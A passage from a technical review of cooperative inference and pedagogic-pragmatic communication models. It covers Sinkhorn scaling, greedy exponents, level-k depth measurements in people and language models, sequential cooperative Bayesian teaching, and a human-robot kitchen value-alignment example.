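Now suppose one agent has M slightly wrong and thinks the odds lean the other way. Each agent reasons from its own version of M and assumes the other shares it. The last two columns give the Transmission Index when the two versions agree and when they lean in opposite directions.

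| Round | Odds for the favoured reading | Its probability | Index, same lean | Index, opposite leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.594 | 0.518 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 446 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

At α = 1, both pairs would stay in the top row forever. At α = 2, a pair with the same lean communicates almost perfectly after six rounds, while a pair with opposite leans almost always fails. In the second pair, the learner is 99.8% sure of the wrong hypothesis, and neither agent can discover the problem by reasoning further. An error in the logarithm of the starting odds grows by a factor of α each round, so six rounds at α = 2 magnify it 64 times.

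### How this compares with the optimum at α = 1

Zaslavsky and colleagues also found that α = 1 separates noise from one-to-one codes, but they asked which pair of agents maximises the objective G, whereas the cross ratio shows where a particular pair ends up. For α above 1, every one-to-one code has the same value of G, including the code that reverses the meaning of every signal. We therefore can't use G to explain why agents with odds of 1.1 to 1 reach one code and agents with odds of 1 to 1.1 reach the other.

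Their threshold also depends on the cost of the data. If some words cost more than others, there may be several thresholds, and the uninformative solution remains optimal at least up to α = 1. In that range, raising α makes the speaker use lower-cost words more often, but her choice of word still gives the listener no information about her meaning. If the cost of a word also depends on what she means by it, the first threshold can fall below 1.

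### Raising λ selects the best code

A *leading diagonal* of a square table is a diagonal whose entries have the largest product. Wang and colleagues prove that, with uniform priors, the transport plan concentrates on the leading diagonals of M as λ grows. If M has only one leading diagonal, the plan approaches a one-to-one code and the index approaches 1.

To see why, compare a leading diagonal with one that has a smaller product. The ratio of the smaller product to the larger is below 1, and raising M to the power λ raises this ratio to the same power, so the ratio goes to zero as λ grows. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio. The leading diagonal's product can't exceed 1 in the limit table, so the other product must go to zero.

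An entry that is on no leading diagonal must vanish. Suppose it stayed above some fixed positive size. The limit table can be written as a weighted average of at most (n − 1)² + 1 codes, so at least one code through that entry would keep a weight above some fixed positive amount. Every entry on that code's diagonal would be at least as large as this weight, so their product couldn't go to zero, as it must for a diagonal that isn't leading.

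Increasing λ can resolve a near-tie that ordinary reasoning barely changes. In the earlier table with two possible codes, raising one entry from 1 to 1.5 increased the index only from 0.5 to 0.502. The index would be 0.67 with λ = 10 and 0.99 with λ = 40. An exact tie stays at 0.5 for any λ.

### Being greedy in every round can select a worse one

The effect of a large α can depend on the size of the table. In tables of any size, the ratio of the products along two diagonals is raised to the power α every round. But this determines the outcome only if the rows and columns also approach their required sums, and greedy agents can drop useful options before that happens.

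Consider three data and three hypotheses. The rows of this table already sum to 1, so it also gives a literal learner's beliefs.

| M | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| d2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| d3 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The only leading diagonal pairs each datum with the hypothesis of the same number. This pairing requires the teacher to use d2 for h2, even though a literal learner would take d2 to mean h1. At α = 2, the teacher's probability of choosing d2 for h2 is 3.3% after one round, 1.8% after two and 0.6% after three. In the limit, d1 and d2 both mean h1, while d3 stands for both h2 and h3. The index is 2/3.

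If the agents instead raise M to the power 10 once and then rescale it until it stops changing, they score 0.999. At λ = α = 1 they score 0.49. Being greedy in every round therefore helps here, but it never reaches the best code. The resting point is also stable, because the next few rounds undo a slight change to the agents' tables. G is −0.69 at this point and 0 for a perfect code, but neither agent can raise it by revising alone.

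Lipinski and Buze (2026), in *Convergence of potential-preserving annealed Sinkhorn algorithm*, analyse an equivalent procedure for solving transport problems. Each step rescales the rows, raises every entry to a power and rescales the columns, as a round of the Rational Speech Act model does when priors are uniform and data have no cost. They track β, the product of the powers so far. If the power is always α, β is α^k after k rounds.

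They prove that, if M has no zeros, some sequence of rounds approaches an optimal transport plan if β goes to infinity slowly enough that the sum of 1/β over all rounds is infinite. That sum is finite for any constant α above 1, and for every such schedule they construct a transport problem in which the procedure settles on a plan with the wrong row totals. The guarantee therefore fails for all the greedy agents in this section, though many starting tables may still lead them to the best code.

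Increasing β by 1 each round does work. The teacher uses a power of 2 in the first round, 3/2 in the second, 4/3 in the third, and so on. Lipinski and Buze prove that the tables converge under this schedule, and the tables in the example above would converge to the perfect code. Only the first round is as greedy as before, and the weaker powers after it leave enough time to correct the row and column sums.

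Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations with a different kind of greediness. They generated random tables of zeros and ones, and in each round the speaker and listener kept only their k most likely options. Small values of k produced nearly one-to-one codes within a few rounds, and accuracy rose sharply when both agents restricted their options this way. But keeping two options worked better than keeping one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents who keep only one option can settle on different codes, and that further reasoning can't fix the mismatch because an option never returns once its probability is zero.

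### Machine teaching as the greedy extreme

In *machine teaching*, a teacher who knows how a learning algorithm works picks the training data that will best lead it to the right answer. Yang and colleagues describe this as a single step of cooperative inference in which the teacher always takes the best option. The learner doesn't consider why she chose the data. In the notation above, α is infinite and the reasoning stops after her first revision.

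Their example is the full version of the earlier one with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. A classifier labels a number negative if it is below the threshold and positive otherwise, and the teacher conveys the threshold by showing two labelled numbers from 0 to 3. Showing 0 as negative and 3 as positive rules out none of the thresholds, but showing 1 as negative and 2 as positive leaves only a threshold of 2.

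| Labelled numbers | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 negative, 1 positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 2 positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 3 positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 negative, 2 positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 negative, 3 positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 negative, 3 positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are the learner's beliefs. Each threshold has one data set that identifies it, and machine teaching always chooses it, so the index is 1. A teacher who sampled in proportion to the same beliefs would score 0.725. The pair that scored 0.611 in the earlier version had only the first three data sets.

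Wang and colleagues object that choosing the best datum for each hypothesis separately may assign the same datum to several hypotheses. In the three-by-three table above, for example, a machine teacher would use d3 for both h2 and h3. However, this is the right choice if the learner is literal. It scores 0.65, while following the leading diagonal would score only 0.52 because the learner would usually misread d2. The leading diagonal is better only if the learner expects the teacher to follow it, in which case the pair scores 1.

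### What greediness costs when the common ground is imperfect

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a small mistake in M switches the learner to a different code. The teacher's table has rows (1, 5, 0), (0, 1, 6) and (0, 0, 1). It is triangular, so she uses a perfect code at any λ. The learner's table is the same except for a 0.1 in the bottom left corner. This entry creates a second code that differs from the teacher's for every hypothesis. The second code has a product of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for the teacher's code.

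The pair scores 0.41 at λ = 1, and the score falls towards 0 as λ grows. (Wang and colleagues give 0.25 at λ = 2, but the correct value is about 0.32.) Greediness lowers the score here because the learner's leading diagonal is the wrong one, and a larger λ makes the learner rely on it more. Even an arbitrarily small error can decide which code an agent reaches if two codes are tied in M and λ is large enough.

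They also tested this on random 50-by-50 tables, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 40. At λ = 40, an entry 10% larger than another counts about 45 times as much. For one agent only, they chose 30% of the entries at random and increased each by 0.3 times the table's largest entry. As λ grew, the index with this disturbance fell further below the index without it. The gap was larger in tables whose entries were more nearly equal, because a disturbance of that size was more likely to change their leading diagonal.

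Greediness therefore makes communication more accurate when the agents share the same M, but riskier when they don't. How greedy the agents should be depends on how often they disagree and how harmful a confident mistake is. In the example with odds of 1.1 to 1, if the partner leans the same way nine times in ten, the average index after six rounds is 0.90 at α = 2, compared with 0.50 at α = 1. If all mistakes are equally bad, greediness is worth the risk whenever the partner leans the same way more than half the time.

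The answer changes if confident mistakes are worse than hesitant ones. Suppose the learner's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, so pure guessing scores −0.69. The average score rises to −0.46 in round 5, then falls to −0.62 in round 6 and −1.22 in round 7. The partner leans the other way one time in ten, so the learner should never be more than 90% sure of what she means. At α = 2, however, its confidence passes 90% in round 5 and keeps rising towards certainty.

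## Stopping after a few levels, and how many levels people use

In the original grass example, agents who sample in proportion need about 500 rounds of reasoning to bring the chance of an error below one in a thousand. People don't reason about a partner's thoughts for that many rounds, so it matters how agents behave when they stop early and how many rounds people actually use.

### Two models of a shallow partner

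In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Rosemarie Nagel used this idea in 1995 to explain how people play a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to some fraction of the average wins.

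In the *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), a level-2 player believes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, rather than all at level 1 as in the level-k model. The two models otherwise have the same structure, with a non-strategic starting point and a whole number of levels above it (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*).

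Camerer and colleagues assume that the numbers of people at each level follow a Poisson distribution, and they found that an average of 1.5 levels fits many games. Suppose players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, and level-0 players guess 50 on average. With an average of 1.5 levels, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1, and so expects an average guess of 40.

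| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the level-k model, guesses keep falling towards 0 as the level rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they never fall below 22, because even the deepest thinkers expect many shallow opponents. A guess of 22 therefore indicates level 2 in the first model but almost unlimited reasoning in the second.

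A robot watching a person walk has to make the same choice between models. In the version of the grass example that starts from route frequencies, a literal robot gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3 after a pavement walk, and a pragmatic robot gives it 1/5. A robot that assumes half of all people are literal and half are pedagogic expects a person to take the pavement 3/8 of the time when walking on the grass is allowed, so it gives "allowed" a probability of 3/11, or about 27%.

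In level-k models, each response is a level, whereas a round of cooperative inference contains two responses, one from each agent. A pedagogic human who responds to a literal robot is at level 1, and a pragmatic robot that responds to her is at level 2. Counted in rounds, both are at depth 1, so levels 1 and 2 in a guessing game are comparable to a single round of teaching and learning.

### Where the existing models stop

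Wang and colleagues sort earlier models of cooperation by how many steps of Sinkhorn scaling each one uses and by whether its agents sample or always take the best option.

| Model | Steps of reasoning | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | Until nothing changes | Samples |
| Cooperative inference | Until nothing changes | Samples |
| Bayesian teaching | 1 | Samples |
| Machine teaching | 1 | Takes the best option |
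| Naive utility calculus | 1 | Samples |
| Rational Speech Act | 1 to 2 | Samples |
| Value alignment | 1 | Takes the best option |

Bayesian teaching selects examples for a learner who updates by Bayes' rule. The naive utility calculus is a theory of how people infer what others want by assuming that those others weigh rewards against costs. Fisac and colleagues' value alignment model pairs a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot in an assistance game. Most of these models, including the ones designed for robots, stop the recursion after a few levels.

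Wang and colleagues argue that stopping early can make communication less effective, using numerals as an example. A speaker looks at three apples and says how many are red. Suppose that "two" literally means "at least two", and so on for the other numerals from zero to three. The table is then triangular, so unlimited reasoning leads to a perfect code in which "two" means exactly two. Stopping early leaves the code imperfect, with a Transmission Index of 0.36 for literal agents, 0.50 after one round and 0.61 after two.

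Wang and colleagues add that the perfect code is closer to how people interpret numerals in experiments. That doesn't show that people reason deeply, because if "two" already means "exactly two" in the shared matrix, literal agents have a perfect code without any reasoning.

They also compared one-step and unlimited reasoning when the agents' common ground is imperfect. They drew random 100-by-100 tables with a few large entries and many tiny ones, because such sparse tables are usually the most sensitive to disturbance. As in their greediness simulations, they disturbed only one agent's table, here by raising 3% of its entries by up to the size of the largest entry. Both agents sampled in proportion, and each plotted point is an average over a million samples.

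As the disturbance grew, the one-step pairs did worse relative to the pairs who reasoned to the limit. In further simulations with 25 to 400 hypotheses, unlimited reasoning was more likely to score higher when the table was larger. The disturbance also changed the unlimited reasoners' plans considerably less than the one-step reasoners' plans. This may be partly because rescaling to the limit removes any error that multiplies a whole row or column, while one step removes only some of it.

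Both agents reasoned to the same depth in all of these simulations, so a designer can't learn from the results what happens when a robot reasons to the limit and the person it is watching stops after one step.

Even at equal depths, the advantage does not always hold when the true table contains zeros. In the earlier grass example, where only the robot allows for people walking on forbidden grass (ε = 0.01), the index for unlimited reasoners falls from 1 to 0.909. For a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot, who stop after one round, it falls only from 0.750 to 0.739. The unlimited reasoners still communicate better, but their index falls about eight times as much.

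### Levels in guessing games

The most direct measurements of depth come from competitive games. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people typically play at levels 1 to 2, even in laboratories with plenty of time and something to write with. In a replication by Kader and Lee (2024) that Zhang and Sarkar cite, people averaged fewer than two levels in two-person guessing games, while language models trained to reason averaged about three.

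*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) reports a similar gap. It classified players by their average guess, which put people and Claude 3.5 Haiku at level 1, most of the other language models at levels 2 and 3, and GPT-4o close to level 4.

A group's average guess is a weak measure of how deeply its members reason. If half of a group guesses 50 and the other half guesses 22, the average is 36, which looks like level 1 even though nobody is at level 1. Fitting a model to the whole spread of choices is better. *CHBench* (2025) did this for language models and found that allowing levels up to 4 was enough, whereas earlier work had found that 3 was enough for people. But the strategies predicted for levels 3 and 4 were almost identical, so a deeper player would have been hard to detect in these data.

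Zhang and Sarkar turn this problem into a formal condition. A game can measure depth up to a given level only if every level up to it leads to a different action. Many games don't meet this condition. In one negotiation game, two players each claim a share of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to ask for everything that is left. A level-1 player therefore claims what the level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims what the level-1 player leaves, which is the same as the level-0 claim.

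They designed a game that passes the test up to level 9. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a number from 1 to 20, which counts towards their score. A player earns 10 extra for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If level-0 players ask for 20, players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes rises, a player can't get it right by subtracting the same number each time.

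Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models on this game and three others, at target levels from 1 to 10. When given a description of how deeply the opponent reasons, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 41% to 54% of the time, mostly because it stopped one level short when the target was above level 4. The best responses it did compute were correct.

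The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even against the least random opponents, accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% in one game but was below 3% in another. Language models can therefore carry out ten levels of reasoning when told how many to use, but they often fail to work out how many they need.

In the human results too, a guess reflects what a player believes about the others as well as how far she can reason. Someone who could work through five levels but expects everyone else to stop at level 1 should play at level 2. People may also change levels as a game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) distinguishes *static* players, who choose a level once and keep it, from *dynamic* players, and proposes that people are dynamic while language models are static.

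Competitive games also don't show how deeply people reason when they cooperate, because a player in a guessing game benefits from being one level ahead of the others, while a teacher benefits from matching the learner.

### How well teachers model learners

Some people don't model the learner at all when they try to teach. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a learner travels down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one. The learner takes the best route it knows, but doesn't know all the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and reveals one connection that should help the learner find a better one.

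A good teacher infers from the route which connections the learner is probably missing. A teacher who relies on a rule of thumb might reveal the connection between the two points with the largest rewards, even though the learner may already know it. In cooperative inference, the good teacher is at depth 1, because she reasons about a learner who doesn't reason about her.

In an earlier experiment with people (Harootonian and colleagues, 2025), the scores formed two clusters. The higher cluster was consistent with teachers who inferred what the learner knew, and the lower one with teachers who used rules of thumb. The 2026 study gave the same 40 trials to a range of language models, with roughly 30 to 40 simulated teachers for most models. Most of them scored near the top, and overall their choices best fit the model of a teacher who infers what the learner knows.

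The human teachers' strategy was also easy to change. When the researchers asked people to mark three connections that the learner might not know, and only then to choose what to teach, they taught better, and the improvement lasted after the researchers stopped asking. So a person who teaches at depth 0 may be capable of depth 1, and a single measurement of her depth could be out of date after a small change in the task. Marking connections first did not reliably help the language models, and it made some of them worse.

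Even teachers who model the learner can do so wrongly. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task and found that they often failed to teach naive learners, despite being confident that they had succeeded. By comparing the teachers with a formal model of a rational teacher, the researchers traced these failures to teachers overlooking hypotheses that learners found plausible. The teachers did choose good examples for the hypotheses they had in mind.

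In the grass example, this would be a missing column in the person's version of M. Suppose she walks across the grass on a Saturday to show the robot that walking on it is allowed. If the robot is also considering the hypothesis that this is allowed only at weekends, her walk can't rule that out. She could reason about the robot for any number of rounds without noticing the problem, because her table doesn't include that hypothesis.

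A learner can help by telling the teacher what it still doesn't know. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate differed from what it actually knew, it might say that the teacher seemed to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about how the shapes were filled in.

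Thirty people taught this learner and two others that didn't track the teacher's beliefs. To keep the comparison fair, the other two could also make two statements at a time. People chose significantly more informative cards when teaching the learner that tracked their beliefs. The teachers improved because the learner corrected their beliefs about it, which is different from reasoning for more rounds.

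People often take the rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues as evidence for full recursion, since their model solves for the fixed point. The 18 students who taught placed inside points in the corners and, after adjusting for area, put 97% of their outside points close to the rectangle's edge. The model predicts both patterns and fits the results of two further experiments with other kinds of concept.

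However, a teacher who thinks only one step ahead would show the same preferences. In a version of the game played on a line of six squares, the teacher conveys a stretch of at least two squares by marking two squares inside it. If the stretch runs from the second square to the fifth, only four possible stretches contain both of its ends, while nine contain its two middle squares. The teacher's best choice is therefore to mark the ends, even when the learner is literal.

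| Teacher | Chance of marking both ends |
|---|---|
| Chooses two squares inside the stretch at random | 17% |
| One round, α = 1 | 26% |
| One round, α = 7 | 88% |
| Unlimited rounds, α = 1 | 100% |

Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 in all their experiments, so a strong preference for the corners had to come from deeper reasoning. If we let α vary, the same preference could come from a shallow, greedy teacher.

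### Separating depth from greediness

The same ambiguity affects Frank and Goodman's word games. After one round of reasoning at α = 1, a listener who hears "blue" favours the blue square over the blue circle by three to two. With unlimited reasoning and all four words equally common, the odds are two to one. But a single round at α ≈ 1.58 also gives exactly two to one, and it matches unlimited reasoning for every other word and object, so no amount of data from this game could distinguish the two.

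The grass example with a 1 wherever the rules permit a route has the same property. A teacher who samples in proportion after k rounds behaves exactly like one who stops after one round with α = 1 + log₂ k. For example, a teacher who samples in proportion after four rounds behaves like one who stops after one round with α = 3.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with data from an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013). In the experiment, a speaker looks at three apples and says that none, some or all of them are red. Listeners then bet on how many are red. Listeners who hear "some" mostly infer "not all", as in Grice's example of the students.

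Both models reproduce this inference. Wang and colleagues fitted the one-step model with λ = 3.4 and a prior in which each apple has a 62% chance of being red. For the unlimited model, they fitted a prior chance of 82%. Any λ gave the same predictions in that model, because each word either fits a number of red apples or doesn't, so raising the table's entries to a power doesn't change the limit. The one-step model needs a high λ to make up for the missing rounds.

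In a simplified version where all four possible numbers of red apples are equally likely, a one-round speaker with λ = 1 says "some" 25% of the time when all three are red. Raising λ to 3.4 lowers this to 2.3%. Keeping λ at 1 but running four rounds lowers it to 2.2%, and in the limit the speaker never says "some" in this case. People's bets are too noisy to distinguish values this close.

The two fits have different priors. If the researchers had separately asked the listeners how often they expected an apple to be red, their answers might have supported one model over the other. Without that measurement, a change in the prior can make up for a change in depth, just as a change in λ can.

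In a suitably designed game, players' behaviour can distinguish depth from greediness. Suppose a speaker describes one of three faces using one word. The first face has a hat, the second has a hat and glasses, and the third has glasses and a moustache.

| M | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Glasses" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Moustache" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To a literal listener, "hat" and "glasses" are equally good descriptions of the second face, since each fits two faces. A speaker who stops after one round therefore chooses between them at random, however strongly she favours the more informative word. A speaker who goes further realises that "hat" is the only word for the first face, while someone who meant the third face would probably say "moustache", so "glasses" is the better word for the second.

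| Rounds | "Glasses" for face 2, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 72% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If people say "glasses" well over half the time and have no other reason to prefer the word, at least some of them must be using more than one round. An experimenter could check for other reasons by swapping the roles of the hats and the glasses. The table doesn't separate every combination of rounds and α, because two rounds with a moderate α can give the same 72% as three rounds with α = 1. Separating those would require longer chains of faces.

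A second game, whose table has no zeros, can help separate the remaining cases. When both agents sample in proportion, the cross ratio of a two-by-two table stays the same at any depth. If it starts at 9 and the speaker's choices have a cross ratio of 81, she must be greedy, but we can't tell from this game alone whether she used one round at α = 2 or two rounds at α = 1.41. We can tell these apart with the game with faces, because a speaker using one round at α = 2 would say "glasses" half the time, while one using two rounds at α = 1.41 would say it 72% of the time. This only works if the experimenter knows M, since a speaker who samples in proportion from her own table with a cross ratio of 81 would look just as greedy.

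Group averages can still mislead. If 64% of all choices are "glasses", everyone might be sampling after two rounds, or 28% of people might always say "glasses" while the rest choose at random. To tell these apart, we need many choices from each person. Franke and Degen (2016) studied individual differences in reference games whose inferences vary in complexity. A model in which people differ in depth predicted the data better than one with the same depth for everyone, especially when people were interpreting words rather than choosing them.

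## Teaching over many steps

So far, the person has had a single walk to teach the rule. If she crosses the park every day, the robot's belief after Monday's walk becomes its prior on Tuesday. The teaching plan depends on that prior, so both agents have to recompute the plan after every walk.

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, turn this into an algorithm. With n possible data, each round has four steps:

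1. Both agents apply Sinkhorn scaling to M until every row sums to 1 and every column sums to n times the learner's current belief in that hypothesis.
2. The teacher divides the column for the true hypothesis by its sum, and draws a datum with the resulting probabilities.
3. The learner finds the row for that datum and adopts it as its new belief.
4. Both agents start the next round with this belief as the prior.

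The teacher can keep track of the learner's belief because she knows its first prior and sees every datum.

### Two rounds on the grass

In the table where people walk on forbidden grass one time in ten, the rows are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5). If the robot starts at even odds, scaling gives rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), as before. When the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement with probability 0.75, and seeing her do so raises the robot's belief in "forbidden" from 0.5 to 0.75.

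In the second round, the columns therefore have to sum to 1.5 and 0.5. Only one table with these totals has the right cross ratio, 9:

| Round 2, after a pavement walk | Grass forbidden | Grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| Walks on grass | 0.576 | 0.424 |

Dividing the first column by 1.5 gives the person's new plan, which is to take the pavement 62% of the time. If the first walk had been on the grass, the robot's belief in "forbidden" would have dropped to 0.25, and she would now take the pavement more often, 85% of the time, to correct the robot's mistake.

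An ordinary Bayesian robot uses M unchanged in every round and assumes that the person does too. The two robots end up with these beliefs:

| Walks so far | Belief in "forbidden", recomputed plan | Ordinary Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| Pavement, pavement | 0.924 | 0.764 |
| Pavement, grass | 0.576 | 0.265 |
| Grass, pavement | 0.424 | 0.265 |
| Grass, grass | 0.076 | 0.038 |

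The order of the walks matters only to the first robot, because it interprets each walk in light of what it believed beforehand.

Under the recomputed plan, oddly, the person walks on the grass increasingly often as the robot becomes certain that it is forbidden, until she does so half the time. This happens because the scaling requires all the rows to have the same total, and the true hypothesis eventually accounts for almost all of every row. The teacher therefore ends up using every datum equally often, which is a more extreme form of the transport plan's constraint.

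### The learner reaches the truth

Wang and colleagues prove that the learner's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 in probability. They assume that M has no zeros, that no two of its columns are proportional, and that the learner starts with nonzero belief in the true hypothesis.

The proof uses two averages over the teacher's possible choices. The first, the average belief in the truth, never falls. While the belief stays within a middle range, such as 1% to 99%, this average rises by at least a fixed amount every two rounds. The average can't exceed 1, so the belief must end up near 0 or near 1.

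The second average, of the odds against the truth, never changes. In the grass example, these odds start at 1. A walk on the pavement has probability 0.75 and lowers them to 1/3, while a walk on the grass has probability 0.25 and raises them to 3, so the average is still 1. If the learner kept some fixed chance of becoming almost certain of a wrong hypothesis, the average would grow without limit. The learner's belief in the truth must therefore end up near 1.

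With a single message, a table without zeros always leaves the Cooperative Index below 1, so Yang and colleagues advised designers to choose models that rule out some outcomes. This advice doesn't carry over to many messages, where any table without zeros is good enough if its columns aren't proportional. Zeros can even stop the algorithm, because there may be no table with the required totals. If nobody ever walks on forbidden grass, this happens whenever the robot's belief in "forbidden" is above 1/2.

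Every round's table has the same cross ratios as M, so the scaling in each round still converges to a unique limit. If two columns of M are proportional, as with the kettle that might be for tea or coffee, still no number of examples will separate them. But the theorems assume that both agents scale to the limit before every datum and then sample in proportion to the resulting probabilities, so they don't cover agents who stop early or favour the best option.

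### Is it faster than ordinary learning?

In the long run, the log odds of the true hypothesis grow by a roughly constant amount per datum. For ordinary Bayesian learning, this rate is the relative entropy between the true hypothesis's column of M and the column of its closest rival. Wang and colleagues prove a similar formula for the average rate of the sequential algorithm. To compute it, we divide each row of M by its entry for the true hypothesis, rescale the columns to sum to 1, and take the relative entropy between a uniform distribution and the closest rival's column.

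If the grass is forbidden, the rival column becomes (0.1, 0.9). Once the robot is nearly certain, a walk on the pavement multiplies the odds for "forbidden" by 5, and a walk on the grass divides them by 1.8. Since the two kinds of walk are equally common by then, the rate is (log 5 − log 1.8)/2, or 0.511. The last row of this table is for a simpler alternative in which the agents compute the plan for the first walk and reuse it every time.

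| Method | Rate if forbidden | Rate if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian learning from M | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| Plan recomputed every round | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| First plan reused every round | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Wang and colleagues compared the first two methods on random tables with up to 50 rows. The recomputed plan had the higher average rate on more than half the tables of every size. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster on all 100 million they sampled. It also did better in the short run on random 20-by-20 tables, where the learner's belief in the truth was higher on average and less variable after both 5 and 30 rounds.

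Wang and colleagues don't prove that recomputing is faster, and sometimes it isn't. If M already has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the first and third methods are the same, and ordinary Bayesian learning has a rate of 0.549, compared with 0.511 for recomputing. Reusing the first plan is faster than recomputing it for every two-by-two table without zeros, unless the cross ratio is 1 and nothing can be learned. Wang and colleagues don't test reusing the first plan, so their simulations show that cooperation helps, but not that the agents need to revise their plan after every datum.

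### What happens if the agents disagree about the starting point

An ordinary Bayesian learner recovers from a bad prior as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth, but a sequential cooperative learner may not, because the teacher relies on knowing the learner's beliefs.

We can work out the damage exactly for two hypotheses. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities over a sequence shows that her chance of producing it is proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the truth after seeing it. In the long run, almost every sequence makes the learner certain of something. So she in effect picks at random among the long sequences that would convince the learner she has in mind of the truth. If she assumes even odds, half of all sequences would convince that learner that the grass is forbidden.

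Now suppose the robot's prior for "forbidden" is really 0.4. Only 40% of sequences would convince it that the grass is forbidden, and all of them are in the half she picks from. So one time in five, she picks a sequence that makes the robot certain the grass is allowed. More walks don't help, because she thinks she has already succeeded and uses both routes equally often. An ordinary Bayesian learner with the same error would need about one extra walk.

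Wang and colleagues conjecture a general bound, based on simulations with three and four hypotheses. If the two priors differ by less than ε, the learner fails with probability at most ε divided by the prior that the teacher assumes for the truth. The bound is reassuring for a handful of hypotheses but not for many. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses and a difference of 0.0005, it would allow the learner to fail half the time.

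They also simulated errors in M. The success rate varied continuously with the error, but small errors in some directions reduced it much more than errors of the same size in others. In a small grid world, where a teacher's moves indicate which of two goals she is heading for, the cooperative agents learned faster than the ordinary ones but were less stable.

### Actions that also get the job done

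The grid world also shows the limits of treating an action as a signal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the teacher's first move is towards her goal 37% of the time and towards the other goal 30% of the time. A person who wanted to reach her goal wouldn't move this way. In an assistance game, she has to weigh what the robot learns from her action against the action's effect on the task.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models this with a quantity Q, the total reward a human and a robot can expect after a given action. Q depends on the state of the world, what the human wants (θ), the robot's current belief about θ, and both agents' actions. The human sees the robot's action first, then chooses her own with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably she picks the best action. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using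 this model of her choices. It then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

These rules are circular because the value of her action depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, which depends on how likely she was to take that action for each θ, which depends on the action's value. A pair of rules that satisfies both requirements is a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, solving for an equilibrium at each step.

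If the human acts only once, the reward is the logarithm of the robot's belief in the truth, and β is 1, her rule becomes the cooperative inference equation for a teacher with no preference among data.

The test case is a kitchen, where a human and a robot make a meal without discussing which one. Both meals need toasted bread, but soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Either agent can chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one scenario, the human wants soup, the robot wrongly expects salad, and the human does nothing on her second turn. A literal robot learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so she must want soup. The human acts identically in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how the robot interprets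 her.

With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the pairs made the right meal with these probabilities:

| Human's reliability | Human acts as a lone expert, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

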